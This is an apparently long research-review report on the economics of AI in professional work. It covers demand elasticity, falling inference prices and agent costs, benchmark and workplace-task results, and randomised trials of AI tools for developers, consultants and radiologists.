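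More steam power always required more coal, but more software doesn't necessarily require more programmers. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox helps workers only if customers respond strongly to price and the human part of the work is hard to replace. If AI could design circuit boards unaided, orders could triple without giving our engineer any extra work.

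The calculation also depends on the price falling as far as the hours, which happens only if human time makes up almost all of the price. If circuit-board design accounts for $1,600 of the price of a $10,000 instrument, halving the cost of the design lowers the price to $9,200. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 13%, and design hours fall by 43%. To keep the hours steady, the elasticity would have to be above 8. If design labour made up half of the price, it would have to be about 2.4. The required elasticity is higher still if firms keep some of the saving as profit. So the popular rule that jobs grow when elasticity is above one overstates the job prospects of engineers whose work goes into a larger product.

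### Evidence on elasticity

There is no settled estimate for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the Jevons argument as a useful way to think but leaves open whether demand will grow faster than costs fall. Cheaper development makes more uses worthwhile. For example, a tool for six people in one office can now pay for itself.

The best evidence so far on consumer software is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which tracked new programs in four online marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat less in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps never found even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time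 to discover them. Many apps are free, so this is only indirect evidence about how customers respond to price. The study also leaves out software that companies buy or build for their own use, which many programmers work on.

Raymond and Dillon observe the combined result inside large firms. Copilot could raise hiring by leading a firm to produce more software, or lower it by letting the firm produce the same amount in fewer hours. A year after a contract review, firms that adopted Copilot because of it were hiring 29% fewer technical workers per quarter than they otherwise would have. So any extra software did not make up for the hours saved, at least at first. Their total technical headcount had not changed, because new hires are a small part of a large workforce. Customers may also have moved between firms, which a study of individual firms cannot measure. Hiring also slowed at firms that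 never adopted Copilot, where the monthly rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

Demand can also grow without reaching professionals. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), customers can now use AI agents to build their own software. Its review of neighbouring markets cites a finding that demand for easily automated freelance work has weakened relative to demand for work that needs manual skills. Customers may now be doing the automatable work themselves, hiring cheaper suppliers, or going without it. If they are doing it themselves, the total amount of software could grow enormously while programmers' hours fall.

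For legal work and research, how clients pay is a better guide to the elasticity of demand than any available estimate. A company facing ten lawsuits would not want twenty if lawyers became cheaper, so its elasticity is close to zero. Someone who now handles a landlord dispute alone might hire a lawyer at half the price, so elasticity among such clients could be well above one. In litigation, cheaper filings by one side also create more work for the other side's lawyers.

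A research laboratory with a fixed grant has an elasticity of demand of exactly one. If each experiment costs half as much, the laboratory runs twice as many, and its scientists work the same hours. But the computing usually comes out of the same grant. If a laboratory with $1 million for salaries moves $200,000 of it to AI, its staff budget falls by a fifth, however many more experiments it runs. A company that funds research for profit could instead spend more on research as each dollar yields more.

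### When every step has to work

The economist Michael Kremer introduced the O-ring idea in 1993, arguing that in some kinds of production a single failed step ruins everything. Autor applied it to automation in 2015. He argued that people and machines each supply something essential, so improving the machine's part makes the human part worth more. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes his passage at length.

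Suppose a circuit-board design has five steps and our engineer gets each one right 90% of the time. All five go right only 59% of the time. If she raised her success rate on design review to 95%, the whole design would succeed about 3.3 percentage points more often, which is worth $52 on a $1,600 board. If AI did the other four steps and got each right 99% of the time, the same improvement in her review would add 4.8 points, or $77. The same skill is worth more because a mistake in another step is less likely to ruin the design.

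Gans and Goldfarb also account for how she uses the time AI saves her. Suppose she spends eight hours on each of five steps, and the quality of each step is proportional to the hours she puts in. If AI takes over one step, she has ten hours for each of the others and does them 25% better. Because the qualities multiply, output rises to 2.4 times its previous level if the AI does its step as well as she did. Output would not fall even if the AI did its step only 41% as well. If the AI took over four of the steps, it would have to do each at least 67% as well as she did to keep output from falling.

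These gains are probably too large, because an engineer who already gets 90% of her reviews right cannot do them five times better by spending five times as long. The direction of the result is more convincing. The result also explains why adoption can come in jumps. Automating one step changes the payoff from automating the next, so a firm may find it best to automate several steps at once, even if the AI has improved only gradually.

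Programming provides a partial test. Demirer and colleagues compared more than 100,000 developers before and after they started using AI tools, matching each with a similar developer from a year earlier. With the newest agents, developers saved 180% more bundles of code changes but released only 30% more finished versions of their software, because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value below one means that output depends on having both. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output could rise by at most 26% without extra human work, however much code the AI wrote.

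The developers chose when to adopt, and most of the data cover public projects, so the exact figures may not carry over to company software. The study also shows a bottleneck, but not that the people who work on it earn more. For pay to rise, the remaining step must be essential and few people must be able to do it. Every taxi journey needs a driver, but once navigation software could give directions, so many people could do the driving that pay grew more slowly than elsewhere.

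The O-ring argument fails once machines can do every necessary step at least as well as the worker and for less money. Imas points out that firms have more reason to automate the last step than the first. A hundred engineers at $166,400 cost $16.6 million a year. A $10 million system that takes over a tenth of their work might save $1.7 million a year, while one that takes over the last task they are needed for saves all $16.6 million. Imas therefore thinks that jobs made up of very few tasks, such as long-haul driving, are in more danger than management consulting, even though consulting has a higher exposure score.

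Pay can start to fall before a job is fully automated. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which automation takes over a growing share of all tasks. At first, almost all of the benefit goes to workers. Later, total wages peak and begin to fall while output is still rising, because too few tasks remain to keep labour scarce. Displaced workers crowd into whatever work people can still do. An engineer whose job still has several human steps could therefore be paid less because of automation in other professions.

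### Predictions for pay, jobs and entry

All of these models take people's skills as given. None describes how a graduate becomes an experienced engineer, so entry is the weakest part of the theory. If AI takes over the work beginners used to learn from, the models show at most that fewer beginners qualify today. They cannot predict how many experts there will be in ten years. The predictions in the table are for one occupation at a time.

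| Model | Pay | Jobs | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's compute ceiling | Cannot exceed the cost of replacing the worker with compute | Remain for people who accept that pay | No separate prediction |
| Autor and Thompson, easy tasks automated | Rises | Fall relative to other occupations | Harder, since the job demands more expertise |
| Autor and Thompson, hard tasks automated | Falls | Rise | Easier for people with less training |
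| Elasticity below one, price falls with hours | Under pressure as workers compete for fewer posts | Fall | Fewer openings |
| Elasticity above one, price falls with hours | Rises until more people finish training | Rise | More openings, if beginners' work still needs people |
| Gans and Goldfarb, some tasks automated | Can rise | Depend on elasticity | No separate prediction |
| Gans and Goldfarb, all tasks automated | No human work left to pay for | Disappear | Closed |

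## Price data: what AI-generated work costs and how good it is

Most of these models take the cost and quality of machine work as given. People quote the cost in three ways, and the trends differ. The price per token, the word fragment that AI models read and write, has fallen a lot for small models and hardly at all for the best ones. The lowest price for an answer of a given quality falls severalfold each year. The cost of running the newest model on the hardest job it can manage has tended to rise each year.

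### Token prices

The *inference price* is what a user pays to run a trained model, and sellers usually quote it per million tokens. They charge more for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input), and they discount input the model has already processed. The discount matters for *agents*, AI systems that work through a job in many steps, because an agent rereads much of the same material at every step.

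*WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, lists model prices as of 12 October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max cost $2 per million tokens of input, $0.25 for repeated input and $6 for output. A small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, cost $0.025, $0.0025 and $0.10 respectively. If our circuit-board engineer has an agent write a test plan, it might read two million tokens, nine-tenths of them repeated, and write 100,000. That would cost $1.45 on Qwen3.8-Max, or about a minute of her time at $80 an hour, and two cents on Nex-N2.5-mini.

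Estimates of how far token prices have fallen depend on which models are compared. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that input prices fell about 60-fold between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and its GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates a 600-fold fall over a shorter period, from $60 for GPT-3 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The smaller fall doesn't mean slower progress, because Luna is a newer and better model than Flash.

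Du also sorts models by price per million input tokens. Prices have halved about every 1.1 years for models under $0.50 and about every 1.6 years for those between $0.50 and $5, but show no clear trend above $5. This is partly because a model whose price drops below $5 leaves the top group. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, provides better evidence that list prices have stopped falling. Zhu tracked 21,024 posted prices and found that the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. In the first seven months of 2026, the prices of models already on the market barely moved. Sellers tend to launch a better model at about the price of the one it replaces, so customers get more for their money without a lower price. These figures exclude the unpublished discounts that large customers negotiate.

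An employer's AI bill can grow even if the price per token doesn't. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If our engineer switches from a chatbot to an agent that uses ten times the tokens at half the price per token, her employer pays five times as much per task. Gartner forecasts that the cost of running a very large model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but that sellers will keep part of the saving and total spending on inference will rise.

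### The price of a given quality

A buyer who only needs work of a certain standard can switch to a cheaper model once one meets it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measured how fast this lowers the price. It took scores that leading models had reached on six *benchmarks*, or standard tests, and looked for the cheapest model that later matched each score.

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The price had fallen 312-fold in 21 months, and the trend Epoch fitted through all the models in between was a 40-fold fall per year. Across the benchmarks and score levels, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch was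 unsure that they would last.

This method has a flaw that became serious in 2025. Newer models often "reason" at length before they answer, so they use many more tokens per question, and a low price per token can hide a high price per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens each model used, which gives the cost of running a whole test. They then fitted an equation of this form to models from April 2024 to November 2025:

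log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

β₂ is the yearly change in the cost of a fixed score. They rescaled the scores so that a gain near 100% counts for more than one in the middle, and their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The evidence is thinnest for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs and is the closest of the three to what professionals do. The estimate there is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on 13 data points, and the margin of error includes the possibility of no fall.

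To find out how much of the fall came from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps their price close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the price of open models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for algorithms, a leftover category that includes things like better training data and the use of large models to train small ones. They attribute the gap between 4.6 and 5.3, a factor of about 1.2, to sellers of closed models accepting thinner margins.

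On the mathematics problems, better algorithms lowered the price by about the same factor, but thinner profit margins accounted for a factor of 2.5. Margins can't shrink forever, so part of that price drop is a one-off.

Epoch has since redone its estimate using costs per question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with one of OpenAI's reasoning models cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

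The price of AI that achieves a given score falls fastest just after that score is first reached. In Roodman and Bye's data, the price initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but after two years the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year. One explanation is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up.

Zhu's index shows prices falling much more slowly, by about 40% a year. It puts every model on a single capability scale built from 64 benchmarks and measures how the price of a given level of capability changed across all the models on sale.

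| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | Cheapest tokens from a model that reaches a given score | To early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest answer at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, averaged over models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

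Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Zhu's index averages over expensive models that a careful buyer would skip. It also tracks the price of tokens, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of a large saving on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model from April 2025 needed 43 million output tokens to reach 27%, and one from December needed 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

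Zhu's results give two reasons for caution about extending the 13-fold trend. The whole fall happened in 2025, mostly in a few months when important new models came out, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. The size of the fall also depends on six older benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Without them, the fall could be as slow as 29% a year. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a *finished task*, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

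For an employer, the price that usually matters is that of the cheapest adequate model, and it has fallen several-fold a year. But a model that is adequate on a benchmark may not be adequate at work. Epoch itself suspects that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than they would elsewhere.

### What the newest models cost to run

The cost of reaching a fixed score on a test is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but gaining one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in late 2024.

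Some of the apparent progress comes from extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as raw scores. Spending mattered much less on the mathematics and software tests. On the mathematics problems, a ten-cent run could match a one-dollar run from three months earlier.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked what this means for the price of AI labour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, gives them software tasks that it has timed skilled people on. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This has grown about sevenfold a year, as *The Customer Is the Builder* reports, and reached 17.4 hours with a model released in April 2026. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, a December 2025 essay, points out that the trend leaves out the bill. He proposes an hourly rate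 for agents:

hourly cost = cost of a run at the time horizon ÷ time horizon

If an agent spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, it costs $13 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

Ord read these rates off a METR chart of time horizon against spending, on which a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task. The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Spending beyond each agent's cheapest point brought diminishing returns. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its performance levelled off. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time.

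The agents with longer horizons also had higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs at the edge of what agents can do are rising exponentially, and that employers will therefore start using agents for long tasks well after METR first records agents completing them. If he is right, a profession has more time to adjust than the headline trend implies.

He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from an older, unusually expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

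The bill for AI agents can rise because they now take on bigger jobs, or because they use more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same job. The Alignment Forum post *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates these causes, and only the second makes AI less competitive with people. METR's records of individual runs suggest that most of the rise comes from bigger jobs. GPT-5's median cost for completing a task that takes a person one to two hours was $1.29. For successive leading models, a successful run near the model's time horizon has cost around 3% of the human price, with no upward trend.

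Ord's method gives higher figures because it divides a spending cap large enough for long tasks by a time horizon of about two hours. The chart shows the horizon an agent reaches when METR caps spending on each task. As the cap rises above $10, GPT-5's horizon grows mainly because the model can finish some tasks that take people four hours or more.

The 3% figure is also biased, since the tasks an agent succeeds at are probably the cheaper ones, and it relies on token counts that don't separate input from output. But these problems would have to be very large, and grow with each model, for Ord's trend to hold. Even with spending limited to one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon still doubles about every three months. On this evidence, compute is a small part of the cost of most tasks that agents can do, and Ord's warning applies to the hardest tasks when a model is new. Epoch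 AI expects the high price of those tasks to be temporary. A job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it would cost $500 two years later if the price fell tenfold a year.

A fairer comparison would give the agent and the person the same job and record how good the result is at each level of spending. Suppose an agent produces a board design that scores 70 out of 100 for $5, 80 for $20 and 82 for $500, and can't score higher. Our engineer reaches 70 in two hours ($160), 80 in four ($320) and 90 in six ($480). The agent saves $155 on a design that only has to score 70, and $300 on one that has to score 80. For a score of 82 she is cheaper, and above 82 only she can do it. A single hourly rate can't show how the savings change with the quality required. The comparison should also include the agent's failures. If an attempt costs $12 and works half the time, a correct result costs $24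 on average, assuming it costs nothing to check which attempts worked.

### How good the work is

OpenAI built its GDPval test in 2025 to compare AI with professionals on their own work. Experienced people in 44 occupations, including engineers, lawyers and nurses, wrote tasks based on things they had produced, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. A model then did the same task from the same files. Other professionals from the occupation compared the two results without knowing which was which. When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

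OpenAI also estimated that the models worked about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts. Those ratios include only the model's running time and token bill, not the time someone spends writing instructions, checking and fixing the result, and fitting it into the rest of a project. When OpenAI assumed that an expert reviews each result and redoes the bad ones, the saving shrank to less than twofold. The tasks also come with complete instructions and all the files, while our engineer spends much of her week finding out what the customer wants.

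Agents now do well on short, well-defined office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) ran 24 models through 690 workplace tasks, such as sending the right email to the right person. The best agent in 2024 completed 43% of them, and the best in 2026 completed 97.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 beat the 2024 leader, GPT-4, at about a hundredth of the cost. The benchmark also counts wrong actions, like emailing the wrong person, which can cost far more than the tokens.

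Whole projects are harder for AI agents. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and video, which took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged that a client would have accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, and the agents tested are several generations out of date. Many of the projects also involve three-dimensional models, sound or video, so the index is not a good guide to jobs made up of text and code.

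Tests like these are still rare. Zhu's collection of scores covered 782 models but had GDPval results for only 11 of them and Remote Labor Index results for 12.

More recent evidence on real work comes from Epoch AI, which tested six models on tasks from its own staff's workload in November 2026. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general capability index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Epoch is one small research organisation applying its own standard, and a model that falls short of it can still save the staff time, depending on how often the output is usable and how long it takes to check.

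### When using AI pays

Suppose a job takes H hours by hand, and the person who does it costs w an hour. Her employer can first pay c for an AI run and have her spend h hours checking the result. With probability p the result is good enough to use, and otherwise she does the job herself. The expected cost is

c + w·h + (1 − p)·w·H

Doing the job by hand costs w·H, so trying AI first is cheaper when

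c + w·h < p·w·H

The left side is the cost of trying, and the right side is the labour that a successful run saves, multiplied by the chance of success.

Suppose the engineer has a five-hour job, and an AI run costs $10, takes her half an hour to check and works 60% of the time. If she does the job by hand whenever the run fails, the expected cost is $10 + $40 + 0.4 × $400, or $210, compared with $400 for doing it by hand from the start. The table varies one of these figures at a time.

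| Case | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| By hand | $400 |
| AI first, figures as above | $210 |
| Compute is free | $200 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | $190 |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time | $130 |
| AI succeeds 10% of the time | $410 |
| Checking takes three hours | $410 |
| The run costs $300 | $500 |

Once a run costs $10, free compute would save only $10 more. The savings from using AI disappear if only 10% of runs succeed, or if the work takes three hours to check. Cheaper tokens still matter for the newest agents on the longest jobs. At Ord's highest rate, $350 an hour, a five-hour job would cost $1,750 in compute, and nobody would use AI for it. At 3% of the human cost, compute for the same job would cost $12. A $300 run that loses money today would start to save money once its price fell below $200, which would take a few months if prices fell 5-fold to 13-fold a year.

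If the first attempt fails, a second costs another $50 in compute and checking. It is worth making if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of success. The chance is usually lower the second time, because a job the AI has already failed is likely to be hard.

The rule assumes that checking catches every mistake. If our engineer misses one in ten of the bad results, 4% of jobs go out wrong. Suppose each of those costs $5,000 in scrapped boards. The missed errors would add $200 to the average job and save $16 of rework, bringing its cost to $394 and wiping out almost all of the gain. Engineers also make mistakes when they work by hand, so a real comparison would count both. AI therefore saves the most money where errors show up quickly or cost little, as in code that comes with automatic tests but not in bridge design.

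The rule also affects which workers a firm prefers. Suppose a first-year graduate earning $45 an hour takes eight hours to do the same job. Without AI, her work costs $360, compared with $400 for the engineer. With AI, if she needs two hours to check the result, the expected cost is 10 + 90 + 0.4 × 360, or $244, compared with $210 for the engineer. The firm now prefers the engineer, although neither person's pay has changed. With other numbers the graduate could still be cheaper, for example if AI made her nearly as quick at checking as the engineer.

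With the original figures, trying AI first would save the firm money at any wage above $4 an hour. The engineer's pay does not fall to $4, because the firm still needs an average of two and a half hours of her time on each job, half an hour to check the AI's work and two hours to redo the failures. The cost of compute caps her pay, as it does in Restrepo's model, only when AI can do the checking and redoing too.

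## Experiments: what happens when professionals are given AI

The success rates and checking times in the circuit-board engineer's example were only illustrative, but experiments can measure their combined effect on real people. The trials in this section compare professionals who have AI with professionals who don't, whereas GDPval compares AI output with a professional's. A *randomised trial* assigns the AI at random, so any difference in speed or quality too large to be luck must come from the AI.

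### Early trials of chatbots

In one of the first trials, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Imas reports the results in a running review of such studies, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026). People with ChatGPT finished 0.8 standard deviations faster (the standard deviation measures how widely people differ), and evaluators who didn't know who had used it rated their work 0.4 standard deviations higher. That gain in quality would take an average writer past roughly two-thirds of the people without ChatGPT. The weakest writers improved most.

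*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the first large study in a real workplace, followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm as it introduced an AI assistant for their conversations with customers. The firm introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the study compares agents who already had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The 2023 version of the paper puts the gain at 34% for novices and low-skilled agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work dropped a little.

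Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found signs that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. If so, the tool that raises novices' output also makes the best agents' know-how less scarce, and their pay depends partly on that scarcity.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors (2023) ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, giving some of them GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work rated 40% better. The researchers also designed one task to be beyond GPT-4, in which consultants had to combine an interview with an executive and the company's internal data. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without it. Imas suggests that they relied too much on GPT-4's confident but wrong answers.

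Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, treats this failure as permanent because a model learns from text and has no experience of life inside an organisation. But one task chosen to defeat a 2023 model is weak evidence for that claim, and a newer model might succeed with the same interview and data. The result is better evidence about how well people check AI's work, since trained consultants let wrong answers through. In the circuit-board example, missed errors wiped out almost all of the saving from AI.

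Dell'Acqua and different co-authors later studied 776 Procter & Gamble employees doing product-development work. AI improved the solutions of both individuals and teams and narrowed the difference between the ideas of technical and commercial staff.

The largest trial, Sweden's MASAI, studied radiologists, a licensed profession. It randomly assigned 105,934 women being screened for breast cancer to have their images read in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 against 109,692). They also found more cancers, 338 against 262, and cleared the same share of healthy women. Cheaper readings don't bring in more patients if a screening programme already invites everyone it means to screen, so a hospital could use the saved hours on other scans or employ fewer radiologists. The trial randomised patients, so it can't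 show which hospitals would do.

### Code completion

Many trials have studied software developers, partly because their work leaves a record. Researchers usually measure output in *pull requests*, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. In an early laboratory test of GitHub Copilot, Sida Peng and co-authors (2023) asked developers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot took about 56% less time than those without.

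*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured how Copilot affected developers in their ordinary jobs. Three companies gave it to randomly chosen developers while others waited for access. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested code as the developer typed. The last column of the table gives the range within which the true effect probably lies, calculated from the published standard errors.

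| Company | Developers | Trial | Change in pull requests | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| An electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The 26% applies to developers who used Copilot, and many who could have used it didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. Over the first 29 weeks, offering Copilot raised completed pull requests by 3.9% on average across everyone invited, compared with the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Cui and colleagues assume that the invitation had no effect on people who ignored it, so they attribute the whole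 gain to those who used Copilot. Averaged over the period, the invitation raised use by about 18 percentage points, which implies a gain per user of 3.9 ÷ 0.18, or about 22%. The main estimate applies the same reasoning to a longer period.

Code quality can fall when developers produce more code. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of compilation attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. Another Accenture trial collapsed when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess which participants had used Copilot, and including that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

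Studies of other kinds of work give similar averages. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the early studies and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%, with some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in studies without random assignment. An average like this mixes very different measures. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity, or things related to it, in research on coding assistants, and a typical study used five.

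### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial tested 16 experienced open-source developers on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

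Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a range of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Professionals' own impressions are therefore weak evidence of how AI affects their work.

METR's result is compatible with the gains at Microsoft. Cui and colleagues counted how much code developers finished in a week, while METR timed individual tasks. A developer who takes on more tedious work because AI makes it bearable would finish more code in a week but might not finish each task faster. AI could also help METR's developers less because they already knew their code well.

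### Why METR had to change its design

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and warned when it published the results that they were unreliable (METR 2026). The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

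The study required developers to do about half of their chosen tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many refused, some by not joining at all. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they also couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

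A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%. If she keeps the last three out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The correction raises the estimated speedup from 6% to about 20%, but the paper deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speedups, to find out how much the selection could be lowering the estimate.

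METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials where everyone does the same set task, and trials that randomise developers instead of tasks. Randomising developers would stop participants from choosing which tasks to submit, but people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join if they might lose it completely. Microsoft had similar trouble and ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for access.

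### Coding agents

Results for autocomplete may not apply to agents, which can carry out a whole task. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) criticizes the main productivity studies for testing only the older kind of tool. METR's second trial did include agents, but selection effects made its results unreliable. The largest study of agents so far did not use random assignment.

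Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026, as the company made Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI available. They used the output of colleagues who never used either agent to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have completed without the agents. Adopters completed 24% more than predicted, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain had not clearly faded after four months. The engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so this gain is in addition to any gain from those.

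The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so something else about them or their projects could explain part of the gain. Reassuringly, Murphy-Hill and coauthors found no gain when they pretended that the rollout had happened three months earlier. They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers completed 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. But a week of small, simple jobs would produce both heavy use of agents and many pull requests.

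All three authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they found a larger gain for Copilot CLI (25%) than for Claude Code (11%). A completed pull request also isn't a finished product. As the section on demand described, Demirer and colleagues found that agents increased code far more than software releases.

Code-related tasks take up 30–40% of the time in a software project, according to *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), a company's survey of its own staff about Claude Code. If the share is 35% and an agent halves the time spent on those tasks, the whole project takes 17.5% less time.

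### Whether AI narrows the gaps between people

We can learn little about what education is worth from trials at a single firm, because everyone in them has passed the same hiring filter. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 adults recruited in Argentina in late 2025. The lower-education group had finished school and completed less than half of any further course, while the higher-education group had completed more than half of one. Each person received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a delivery service or an appliance shop, and had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

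The scores below are in standard deviations, counted from the average of the lower-education group without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 0 | 1.24 |
| Higher education | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between less-educated and more-educated people, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Less-educated people with AI also did much better than more-educated people without it.

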